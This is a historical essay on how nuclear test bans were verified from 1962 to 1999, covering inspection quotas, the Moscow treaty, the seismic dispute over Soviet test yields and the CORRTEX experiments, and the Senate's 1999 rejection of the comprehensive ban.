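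If a country hides one test among 60 unidentified events and inspectors choose 12 of them to visit at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of going to the right place. With three visits, the chance is 5 per cent. If the country holds three tests, the chance of at least one correct visit is about 49 per cent with 12 visits a year and 14 per cent with three. Inspectors could do better than chance by using intelligence reports to identify suspicious places, and the mathematician John Tukey was working out how to choose well. But they would also have to find the evidence once they arrived, and Harold Brown wrote in December 1959 that an inspection had a "very small" probability of success. If he was right, neither three visits nor ten would have caught many cheats, and the case for inspections was mainly that a cheat could not be sure of escaping.

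Dean gave the Soviets a practical reason for refusing two or three inspections a year. He said the United States would never want to use its last inspection with months of the year left, so three would in practice amount to one.

### Black boxes and a disputed offer

In September 1962, at one of the Pugwash conferences where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed putting sealed, automatic seismic stations on the territory of each nuclear power. The stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes", were meant to reduce the need for foreign inspectors. They would need no resident foreign staff, and the seal would guard against the tampering that had worried the Western experts in 1958. Berkner's panel had recommended unmanned stations in 1959, though in far greater numbers.

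Khrushchev adopted the idea. In a letter to Kennedy on 19 December, he offered three boxes and agreed that foreigners could help run them. He also accepted two or three inspections a year, which he said matched an American offer. According to him, Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, on 30 October that the United States would settle for two to four.

Kennedy replied on 28 December that there had been "some misunderstanding". In the reply, published as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), he wrote that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev had also written that the United States had agreed to the boxes at the Pugwash conference. Kennedy answered that the American scientists there had spoken only for themselves and that none was a seismologist.

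The evidence favours Dean, but his account shows how the confusion could have arisen. He wrote that in late October Kuznetsov asked whether two or three inspections would be enough. Dean answered "emphatically no", and added that the Soviets would find the Americans reasonable if they accepted the principle of inspection. When they met again the day after the November elections, Kuznetsov reminded him that he had spoken of a "small" number. Dean did not deny it, and decided to specify that "small" meant eight to ten.

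No American record of the October conversation exists. The interpreter, Alexander Akalovsky, supported Dean's denial, but both men were defending their own side. The Soviet version also changed. Khrushchev wrote of two to four inspections in December, but by February Kuznetsov was claiming exactly three. Most likely Dean said "small" and the Soviets supplied the figure they wanted. But if Dean's account of the November meeting is accurate, Kuznetsov knew the real American figure six weeks before Khrushchev wrote his letter. In that case, either Khrushchev did not hear of it or he hoped to hold the Americans to the lower number.

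Kennedy rightly objected that all three Soviet sites for the boxes lay outside the regions with the most earthquakes. He wrote that stations there would help to detect events but would do little to identify earthquakes, because that required instruments near the earthquakes. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent. Khrushchev agreed on 7 January to move two of the three boxes.

William Foster, the head of the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, met Soviet negotiators in New York later that month. Goodby took a *National Geographic* map to the Soviet mission and marked with crosses where the Americans wanted their boxes. The Americans thought seven might be enough, but the Soviets would not go above three.

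The two sides were closer on inspections than they appeared, since Kennedy had authorised Foster to settle for five. But the Americans wanted to agree on what inspectors could do before agreeing on the number of visits, while the Soviets would discuss only a figure of two or three. The talks ended on 31 January. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one". He had disliked making that concession and had apparently believed it would settle the matter, but the Americans had asked for more.

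### Congress in the spring of 1963

On the day the New York talks ended, Teller gave a paper to a group of influential Republican congressmen. He told them that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to accepting a moratorium that nobody policed. Representative Craig Hosmer, who chaired the Republican committee on nuclear testing, led much of the criticism that followed.

At the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearings on monitoring in March, Carl Romney was far more hopeful than he had been in 1959. He testified that the system under consideration could detect most tests down to 1 kiloton in granite, 2 to 6 in tuff and 20 in loose soil. But he also said that decoupling could weaken a signal by a factor of 200. From these two figures, one could conclude that a tester might hide 200 kilotons in granite, which made the improvement in detection seem irrelevant. The factor was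 later lowered to about 70 after the Sterling test, and even a 70-kiloton test would have needed an impractically large cavity.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed a complete ban because they thought a treaty without a threshold would invite cheating and because they wanted to keep testing whatever the Soviets did. In April they wrote that the United States could keep its superiority only through "an energetic test program in all environments". McNamara answered such objections by saying that the country would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one. But the Chiefs would testify to the Senate, and the administration knew their opposition could defeat any treaty.

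A partial ban had better prospects. The Chiefs may have been more open to one, and most of the leading senators whom American officials had approached earlier saw no problem with it. According to Delcoigne's *The Test Ban Treaty*, 34 senators proposed a resolution at the end of May in favour of a partial ban.

### The Moscow treaty and its price

On 10 June Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the three powers would hold talks in Moscow, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he said that Western demands for inspection had made an underground ban impossible, and accused the West of using inspection as a cover for spying. He therefore offered to sign a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water,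 and for the first time did not also ask for a moratorium on underground tests.

Averell Harriman, for the United States, and Lord Hailsham, for Britain, met Khrushchev on 15 July and began by proposing a complete ban. Khrushchev took back every concession he had made on inspections, and when they offered safeguards against spying, he compared them to a cat promising not to eat mice. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, tried to meet his Soviet counterparts, but officials told him they were all away or busy. The negotiators then turned to the previous August's draft of a limited ban, changed it slightly, and initialled the result on 25 July. The three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

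A week later the Joint Chiefs agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, which became known as safeguards. They wanted an aggressive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better monitoring of other countries. Kennedy accepted all four. Glenn Seaborg, who had succeeded McCone at the Atomic Energy Commission and favoured a test ban, later called this "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". The third safeguard alone, which kept ships, aircraft and staff on standby until 1993, cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion.

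The weapons scientists who testified in August disagreed about the treaty.

| Witness | Position | View of the limited treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Teller | Former director of Livermore | Opposed it, because the United States needed tests in the air to study the effects of weapons |
| John Foster | Director of Livermore | Opposed it on "purely technical-military considerations" |
| Norris Bradbury | Director of Los Alamos | Supported it if the government tested vigorously underground |
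| Hans Bethe | Physicist and former presidential adviser | Supported it as a first step, but regretted the lack of a complete ban |

For five years Teller had said that nobody could police a ban on underground tests. The treaty before the Senate did not ban them, yet he told senators that by approving it they would "have given away the future safety of this country". So verification cannot have been his only objection to a test ban, or even the decisive one. Bradbury, whose laboratory also depended on testing, could accept the treaty because it allowed underground tests to continue.

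The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19. Richards and Zavales mistakenly give the date as 29 September.

### Why underground tests stayed legal

Doubts about seismology had their greatest direct effect in 1959, when they led Eisenhower to conclude that nobody could control underground tests. They mattered less to Kennedy and McNamara, who were willing to accept imperfect verification. Michael Wright, who represented Britain in Geneva, pointed out in an essay published with Delcoigne's that honest scientific advice had to change with the data, so statesmen were trying to base lasting policies on changing advice. The American demand fell from 20 inspections to seven as the earthquake counts fell, but each reduction came after the Soviets had settled on a lower figure or withdrawn their offer.

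By 1963 doubts about verification influenced the negotiations mainly through the Senate. With 99 senators voting, a treaty needed 66 votes. Nineteen senators opposed even a treaty that required no inspections, so a complete ban would have failed if another 15 had joined them. Kennedy also wanted to win by a wide margin. Goodby recalls that most of the American negotiators doubted the Senate would accept three inspections but thought it might accept five. Because of the Senate, the difference between three and five mattered far more than its effect on the chance of catching a cheat could justify.

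Soviet secrecy mattered at least as much. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", and he had just caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who had been passing military secrets to the West. His fear of spying was justified. Kennedy assured him that the United States would not use inspections to gather other information, but Eisenhower had privately valued them as a way of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Some Westerners at the talks, such as John Trattner, who reported on them for Voice of America, thought the Soviets never wanted an effective ban at all. But in March 1960 the Soviets accepted the American threshold and asked for a halt to smaller tests too, which is hard to reconcile with that view. By July 1963, however, Khrushchev would accept no inspections, so the Moscow talks would not have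 produced a complete ban even if the United States had lowered its demand to three inspections.

The exemption suited many people because they wanted to go on testing. Teller had asked for it before the Hardtack data existed, and the Chiefs made a large underground programme a condition of their support. Soviet generals had likewise pressed Khrushchev to end the moratorium. The laboratories could not dictate policy, since Eisenhower kept the moratorium going against the advice of McCone and the Defense Department. But their opposition made a complete ban harder to achieve than a limited one, which let them keep most of what they wanted.

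The largest technical obstacle to a threshold treaty came from an inaccurate count of earthquakes, and better seismology would have had the best chance of removing it in 1960. The Americans then believed that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, and they asked for 20 inspections, a fifth of that number. By 1962 they expected only 10 to 15 events a year above that size to remain unidentified. A fifth of that is two or three, and 30 per cent is three to five. Had they known this in 1960, their own rule would have produced roughly the number of inspections that the Soviets offered that July. The Americans might still have refused, for Dean's reason that three inspections amount to one, and the U-2 affair had already soured relations.

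A complete ban in 1963 was a harder case, because it would also have covered small tests. The newer counts gave about 170 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4, against 40 above 4.75. If the same share had remained unidentified, that would have left 40 to 65 events a year. Inspecting a fifth of those would have meant eight to 13 inspections, close to what the Americans were asking for that winter. Comparing surface waves with P-waves would eventually have cut the number of unidentified events much further. It would not have answered Romney's point about cavities, or changed the Chiefs' wish to test or Khrushchev's refusal to admit inspectors, though the Americans might have stopped asking for inspections if very few such events had remained.

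Later events suggest that better seismology alone would not have been enough to secure a ban on underground tests. By the late 1960s monitors could identify nearly all events down to magnitude 4.5, better than the threshold treaty proposed in 1960 would have required, yet the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than twenty years. The 1963 treaty had removed the fallout that first made the public demand a ban, and the safeguards had committed the United States to a large underground programme.

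## The dispute over Soviet test yields, 1974 to 1990

On 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons and so left most of them legal. Seismic stations all over the world can detect an explosion that large and tell it from an earthquake, so the old arguments about small tests and cavities hardly applied. Checking compliance depended on estimating each test's yield. An analyst whose estimates ran a third too high would mistake a legal 120-kiloton test for a violation.

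Verification did not determine the 150-kiloton limit. *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the American arms-control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Stations outside the Soviet Union could readily have monitored any of the three limits, but the highest interfered least with American weapons work. A limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because the Soviets had a remote test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, while large explosions in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas.

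The limit did not take effect until the end of March 1976, and the United States used the time before then to test new warheads at two to seven times the permitted yield. Livermore's director later told Congress that these tests had supplied the data for the MX and Trident II missile warheads, and that his laboratory assumed the Soviets had done the same.

The treaty also provided for a data exchange that could have partly resolved the dispute that followed. Once both countries had ratified the treaty, each would give the other the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct part of its test sites. Seismologists could then have calibrated their formulas for Soviet rock, although the treaty gave them no independent way to check the Soviet figures. But Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban instead, and Reagan wanted new verification terms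 before ratifying it. Both sides said they would respect the limit in the meantime, but they did not exchange the data until June 1988.

### Hot rock under Nevada

American analysts converted magnitude into yield with a formula fitted to explosions in Nevada and French explosions in the Sahara. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs much of the energy of P-waves passing through it. The mantle beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cold and absorbs little. At distant stations, P-waves from a Soviet explosion are therefore about twice as strong as those from an equal explosion in Nevada. The Saharan tests did not reveal the problem because the mantle there resembles Nevada's.

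Longshot, the American test in the Aleutians that had helped seismologists compare surface waves with P-waves, showed in 1965 that the Nevada formula could be wrong by a factor of almost four in colder rock. Its yield was 80 kilotons, but the formula gave 300. The error would not necessarily be the same in Kazakhstan.

Surface waves provided a check on the P-wave estimates because they largely bypass the hot mantle. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) compared the two estimates for each of 33 Soviet explosions. The Nevada P-wave formula gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. Other evidence also suggested that the mantle explained the difference. More heat flows out of the ground in the western United States, and P-waves just below the crust travel at 7.9 kilometres per second under Nevada, compared with 8.2 to 8.3 under the Soviet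 sites.

Analysts subtract the bias correction from the magnitude of a Soviet test before they convert it into a yield. For large explosions in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh used this formula, with Y in kilotons:

log₁₀ Y = 1.25 mb − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. The formula shows how much the estimate depends on the correction.

| Bias correction | Estimated yield of a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2 |
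|---|---|
| None | about 630 kt |
| 0.2 | about 355 kt |
| 0.35 | about 230 kt |
| 0.45 | about 175 kt |

The Nevada formula was also open to argument. Lynn Sykes and his colleagues used a correction of only 0.35, but with their own formula and magnitudes they put the six largest tests in Kazakhstan at 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of 153. A difference of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third, so a small disagreement about the correction or the formula could determine whether a test was judged legal.

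### Half a correction

As soon as the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviets rejected the charge. By 1985 the Americans had sent 13 inquiries about explosions that seemed too large, and the Soviets had sent eight.

In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that Soviet magnitudes needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. Evernden and Marsh give the chosen value as 0.2, when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk. The panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating the yield of a Soviet test. A low correction makes a real violation less likely to pass as legal, but it also makes legal tests near the limit look like violations. That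 may be sensible for an intelligence service that wants early warning, but it is a poor basis for public accusations. From 1981 the government used its estimates to make such accusations, repeatedly telling Congress that the Soviets had committed "likely" violations.

Critics of the treaty thought any correction was too generous. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, called the bias "at best an educated guess" and said Carter had adopted it to avoid challenging Moscow. That charge leaves out Longshot and the research on the bias that Defense Department scientists had published in the early 1970s.

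The foundation had a better argument, based on the pattern of Soviet tests. Explosions at the same site share the same bias, so analysts can compare them without knowing how large the bias is. The largest tests in Kazakhstan rose from magnitude 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 a few years later, which means their yields roughly tripled. If the first tests were at the limit, the later ones were far above it.

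But nobody knew whether the first tests had been at the 150-kiloton limit. If the later ones were at the limit, the earlier ones had yields of about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the Soviets had tested in a similar pattern in Kazakhstan during the two years before the treaty. They may also have moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, where they had conducted all their very large explosions before 1976. The pattern is equally consistent with cheating and compliance.

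Intelligence about Soviet missiles provided another check on the bias. The CIA believed, from non-seismic evidence, that the warheads deployed between 1973 and 1976 had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. A correction of 0.2 gave yields of 600 to 800 kilotons for five large pre-treaty tests at Novaya Zemlya, but the Soviets had no known warhead of that size. A correction of 0.35 gave 400 to 500 kilotons. This check assumes that the Soviets tested the warheads at full yield, but it does not depend on any theory about the Earth's mantle.

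As evidence accumulated, government panels recommended a larger correction, and officials raised it several times. With a correction somewhat below 0.35, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests still had estimated yields above 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. One would expect both results if the two countries were testing up to 150 kilotons, because about half the estimates for tests exactly at the limit will be too high.

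Livermore's statistical studies concluded that the Soviets were observing a yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons, and the head of its verification programme told the Senate so in February 1987. The CIA also found no evidence of violations, according to Evernden and Marsh. Neither institution had an obvious reason to excuse the Soviet Union. The seismic evidence could not rule out a small excess, since Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the largest tests. They suspected that the seismology still contained an error, and argued that the Soviets would learn nothing from a 175-kiloton test that they could not learn from a 150-kiloton one. Two formulas that seismologists fitted in 1992 put a 150-kiloton explosion at the Soviet site at magnitudes of 6.1 and 6.2, so the magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests were close to those expected from a test within the limit.

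*Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, went further than most critics and said officials knew the accusations were false when they first made them. Scientists had published correct methods before 1974. But the 1977 panel openly chose a low figure out of caution, and some experienced seismologists still doubted the higher one ten years later. The evidence that officials were careless with uncertain figures is much stronger than the evidence that they lied.

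### The factor of two

The administration also argued that seismology was too imprecise, whether or not the Soviets had complied. It put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so estimates for a 150-kiloton test could range from 75 to 300 kilotons, though more than half would fall between 118 and 190.

Robert Barker, the Defense Department official who led the American negotiators, told senators in 1987 that a test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300 or as low as 75. The range was correct, but the wording made 300 kilotons sound likely when it was the upper limit of the range. If the Soviets had exploded 300 kilotons, the chance of an estimate of 150 or less would have been about one in 40, the same as the chance of an estimate above 600.

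A country that cheats cannot control whether random error makes a test look smaller or larger than it was. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test has about one chance in five of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the chance that three such tests all would be is less than one in 100. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, puts the chance for two 300-kiloton tests both being measured that low at one in 1,600. The Nixon and Ford administrations had reasoned in this way when they accepted an uncertainty of a factor of two. The uncertainty they accepted was slightly larger, because "factor of two" then referred to 90 per cent confidence rather than 95.

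These calculations treat the errors as independent. But part of the factor of two came from doubt about the bias, and an error there would shift the yield estimates for every Soviet test in the same direction. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a country could exploit such an error if it was large enough and the other side did not recognise it. This was a real weakness in relying on an uncalibrated site, but the American correction was too small, so the error disadvantaged the Soviets.

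Barker also argued that cheating had become more valuable. In 1974 the Soviets had deployed much larger warheads, but by 1987 most warheads on their long-range missiles were in the 500-kiloton range, so they could now learn more about their deployed weapons from tests of 300 to 450 kilotons. His point about military significance was reasonable, though both sides had probably tested such weapons before the limit took effect, and weapons designers had become better at predicting full yields from smaller tests.

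Seismologists could reduce the random error by measuring the same explosion in several ways. Besides P-waves, they could use surface waves and Lg waves, which stay trapped in the Earth's crust and can cross a continent. If each method has an uncertainty factor K and the errors are independent, combining Z methods gives a factor F:

F = K^(1/√Z)

If each method has an uncertainty factor, K, of 2, combining two methods lowers the factor to about 1.6, and combining three lowers it to 1.5. Averaging helps because one method will often overestimate the yield when another underestimates it. Scientists funded by the Defense Department confirmed that the methods' errors were independent in Nevada. P-waves alone gave a factor of 1.45 there, Lg waves 1.74, and a measure based on surface waves 2.13. A weighted average of the three had a factor of 1.33.

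Averaging does not remove an error in the bias correction, so the expected factor for Soviet tests was 1.5 to 1.6 rather than 1.3. To remove that error, the Americans had to calibrate their estimates by measuring the seismic waves from Soviet explosions whose yields they could establish independently.

### A cable beside the bomb

From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for a different method, CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the device and lower an electrical cable into the second hole. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom upward, and instruments on the surface record how fast the working part shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers can work out the yield if they know the properties of the rock.

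In 1986 the administration predicted that CORRTEX would measure Soviet tests above 50 kilotons to within a factor of 1.3. The prediction was based on four trials of the second-hole arrangement in Nevada and applied only to types of rock in which the United States had experience. The Office of Technology Assessment found that seismology could be equally accurate once the Americans had calibrated the Soviet site.

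| Method, for tests near 150 kilotons | Factor of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Seismology at the Soviet site, as the administration described it | 2 |
| Combined seismic methods, site not calibrated | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Combined seismic methods, site calibrated | 1.3 |
| CORRTEX at the Soviet site, predicted | 1.3 |

CORRTEX, which officials called a "direct" measurement, infers the yield from the motion of the surrounding rock, as seismology does. An error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb changes an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which few thousandths of a second of the record the analyst uses. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, one interval gave an average of 110 kilotons and a narrower one gave 60. Analysts knew which interval to use because they had tested in that rock before.

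The method was also intrusive, because foreign staff would have to spend about ten weeks at the test site before each explosion and would see how the other side prepared its tests. The method could not detect secret tests, since someone has to install the cable beforehand. Lamb thought it was best used to calibrate seismic methods with one or more explosions, and the Office of Technology Assessment saw no need to keep using it after that.

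The administration had some good reasons for proposing the cable. It would give an independent check on Soviet yields, which the 1974 data exchange would not, and it would put American inspectors on a Soviet test site for the first time. But the demand for precision within a factor of 1.3 was hard to explain. At that precision, a 164-kiloton test would have only one chance in four of appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit, and nobody had shown that the difference between 150 and 164 kilotons mattered.

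In 1988 the two governments tried both methods in a Joint Verification Experiment. The Americans fired the first test, Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August while Soviet scientists watched. Press reports gave its expected yield as about 140 kilotons. The American seismic network measured about 140, but the two CORRTEX cables read about 155 and 163. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'".

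Both cable readings were within a factor of 1.3 of 140 kilotons, the accuracy promised for Soviet sites. But if the method was accurate to a factor of 1.15 in Nevada, as the administration claimed, the chance of two readings that high was only about one in 300, by Lamb's calculation. The true yield is also uncertain. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side of the experiment, said in 2005 that it had been 180 kilotons, which would make the seismic estimate the least accurate. One explosion therefore cannot settle which method was better. The State Department declared Kearsarge, an American test, within the limit even though the readings from its preferred method were above it.

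The second explosion took place at Semipalatinsk in September. Because the United States favoured CORRTEX, it chose not to collect nearby seismic data that would have helped calibrate the rival method. It also refused to release the yields Moscow had supplied for the experiment from five earlier Soviet tests, although a Soviet official said his government was willing to make them public.

In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, which provided some of the missing evidence. A Norwegian array had recorded Lg waves from four of the more recent tests. Even at that distance, all four seismic estimates were within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields. The sample was small and the published yields came from a Soviet source, but the accuracy matched what seismologists had predicted for a calibrated site.

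### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

By then Americans had been recording earthquakes and explosions near Semipalatinsk for three years. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around the test site. The two governments had argued about stations on Soviet soil since 1958. The data let seismologists compare the Nevada and Semipalatinsk regions much more directly. One group found a magnitude bias of 0.45 ± 0.05 between western Nevada and the Semipalatinsk area.

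In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union to continue this work. The Soviets seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan during negotiations over the defence budget. That year Barker complained to senators that seismologists had "no empirical data, no hard data" on which to base their Soviet yield estimates. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that comparing Soviet seismic stations with CORRTEX "would serve no practical purpose" and that there was too little data to support the claims made for seismology.

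The complaint about data was partly true, but the administration had turned down a good way to address it. The administration's opposition did not last, or at least was not shared by the whole government. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the Geological Survey started a joint programme with the Soviet academy. By 1993 the programme had 11 stations running in the former Soviet Union.

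### Romney's reply

Carl Romney, whose testimony had discouraged Congress in 1959, was still arguing about Soviet explosions in 1988, when Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Estimates Yield Criticism* printed a letter from him and two other seismologists, Thomas Bache and Alan Ryall. They accused Evernden and Marsh of using evidence selectively.

One of their objections was that surface waves could give yields that were too low and so exaggerate the bias. An explosion can release strain already stored in the rock, which produces surface waves that may partly cancel those of the explosion itself. Evernden and Marsh had written that there was no evidence of such an effect on the large Soviet tests, while the letter called it established "beyond doubt". Sykes and Cifuentes (1984) had already dealt with much of the problem in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*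 by calibrating their estimates with tests that had released little or no such strain, and they still found a large bias.

The letter also cited an experiment comparing Nevada with sites in eastern North America, chosen to give an upper limit for the Soviet bias. The measured bias was small, and scientists had to make large corrections to raise it even to 0.25. The three accepted that such experiments were inconclusive, but thought it wrong to leave one out because of its conflicting result. Their main argument was that nobody could estimate yields precisely at a site without explosions of known size.

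Evernden and Marsh answered that three Defense Department panels had rejected the views of Bache and Romney, and that the letter included no estimate of the bias. Their strongest evidence was the new figure of 0.45 from the private stations, which was not available when they wrote their article. Their yield estimates still showed some uncertainty. For the Soviet tests supposedly at 150 kilotons, P-waves gave an average of 175 kilotons and surface waves gave 115.

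Romney and his colleagues were right that the site needed calibration and that their opponents sounded too certain. But an uncertain yield is no more evidence of a violation than of compliance, and the letter did not claim that the Soviets had cheated. The administration, however, treated uncertainty as evidence of cheating. In June 1988 the director of the arms-control agency told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling violations likely.

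### Was delay the purpose?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the problems of seismology to delay one. Both men had a stake in the dispute. Van der Vink worked for the university consortium that was installing stations in the Soviet Union, and Paine for the group that had set up the private ones. But their best evidence came from someone on the other side, Frank Gaffney, who had been a senior Pentagon official for nuclear arms control. In September 1988, soon after leaving the government, he wrote that some officials regarded the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues". They reasoned that the more time negotiators spent on a technique that was useless for a complete ban, the easier it would be to resist demands for one. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same that autumn.

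Gaffney opposed a ban and had no reason to invent a story that embarrassed his former colleagues, so his remarks are good evidence that some officials wanted delay. They do not prove that everyone who favoured CORRTEX wanted delay, or that its supporters disbelieved their own technical claims. The decision to reject the 12 stations fits his account well, as does the administration's response to the Office of Technology Assessment's study. Administration witnesses called the study "flawed" at a congressional hearing but never supplied the technical evidence that the committee requested.

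The theory does less to explain why there was no complete ban. Reagan openly opposed one, declined to resume the negotiations that had adjourned in 1980, and refused to join when the Soviet Union stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985. He would probably have refused even if seismologists had agreed on the bias. The dispute over yields mattered more in Congress, where members who wanted further limits had to answer a technical question first. Moscow also had reasons to go along with CORRTEX. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that his government had not wanted to offend Washington while it sought agreements on strategic and conventional weapons.

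The dispute did produce some cooperation that outlasted it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with making ratification possible. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped alleging "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. In June the two governments signed new protocols that allowed inspectors to measure yields at each other's test sites. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September. The administration said it would need a period of experience with the new procedures before it considered further limits, but did not say how long. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

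## Verification in the Senate's 1999 rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

The treaties of 1963 and 1974 let American laboratories keep testing underground. In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium, which the Clinton administration extended while it negotiated a complete ban. But until August 1995 the Defense Department would accept only a treaty that allowed tests of up to 500 tons, as Majority Leader Trent Lott recalled in a speech on 8 October 1999 (Congressional Record 1999).

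The five recognised nuclear powers could not agree on how large the permitted tests should be. Countries without nuclear weapons saw the exemption for these tests as a way for the five to keep improving their arsenals while taking credit for a ban. Their opinion mattered because in 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons, had to decide whether to make it permanent. They made it permanent, and in *Cohen Testimony on Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) the defence secretary, William Cohen, said many of them agreed because the nuclear powers had committed to a test ban.

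Scientific advice also made a zero-yield ban easier to accept. On 3 August 1995 a JASON panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, which included four experienced weapon designers, reported that American weapons were safe and reliable and that the country could join a ban "of unending duration". The panel saw little value in the half-kiloton tests that a zero-yield ban would rule out. Eight days later Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size.

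The laboratory directors wanted assurances in return for supporting the treaty. Paul Robinson, who had negotiated the 1990 verification protocols and was director of Sandia by 1999, described the bargaining in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* (1999). The White House asked the directors, "What would it take to get you on-board?" and kept adding promises until there were six. The first five covered a programme to maintain the weapons without tests (stockpile stewardship), modern laboratories, readiness to resume testing, better monitoring and better intelligence. Robinson thought the sixth was by far the most important. Under it, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty if the government could no longer certify that a critical type of weapon was safe and reliable. Kennedy had won the Joint Chiefs' support with similar safeguards in 1963, but his included a large programme of underground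 tests.

### What zero does to verification

A zero-yield ban is in one respect easier to monitor than the 150-kiloton limit set by the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Analysts do not have to estimate an explosion's yield, because evidence that it was nuclear is enough to prove a violation.

No instrument can confirm that a country has carried out no nuclear explosions, however small. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped create the first hydrogen bombs, wrote in *Testimony in Support of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) that seismometers cannot distinguish an experiment with 200 pounds of chemical explosive from one that also has a nuclear yield equal to a single pound. The United States had carried out scores of hydronuclear tests, which were designed to release less nuclear energy than four pounds of explosive. The treaty bans such tests, and Garwin accepted that its monitoring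 system would very likely miss them.

The treaty also leaves its central term undefined. Robinson said that negotiators could not find wording that would ban weapon tests but still allow fusion research and other laboratory work. The United States understands the treaty to ban "supercritical" experiments, in which the chain reaction grows, and to allow "subcritical" ones, in which it dies out. According to Robinson, only the experimenter can verify that distinction.

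Lott argued that Russia did not share this understanding. In April 1999 Viktor Mikhailov, by then a deputy minister of atomic energy, had said that Russia's weapons programme needed hydronuclear experiments with "practically no release of nuclear energy". A 1997 book from one of the two Russian weapons laboratories distinguished hydronuclear tests from nuclear tests. Eisenhower had apparently made the same distinction, since he authorised some hydronuclear tests during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. The Russian statements do not establish how the Russian government interpreted the treaty, but they gave senators reason to worry that two countries could do different things and both claim to comply, a problem that better seismometers would not have solved.

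Lott was less accurate about the history. He told the Senate that only Clinton had sought a permanent ban at zero yield, and that Kennedy had made no serious attempt at a comprehensive treaty. But Kennedy's draft treaty of August 1962 also had no yield threshold, and he spent almost a year negotiating over inspections.

### The Kara Sea earthquake

In August 1997, eleven months after Clinton signed the treaty, the United States accused Russia of conducting a nuclear test, but the suspected test turned out to be an earthquake. Sykes reconstructed the sequence from press reports and public seismic data. On 14 August, Russia conducted what was probably a subcritical experiment at its test site on Novaya Zemlya, and the Americans observed the preparations, presumably by satellite. Such experiments are hard to distinguish from nuclear tests from above because they take place underground and use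 much of the same equipment. On 16 August, an earthquake of about magnitude 3.5 occurred under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site.

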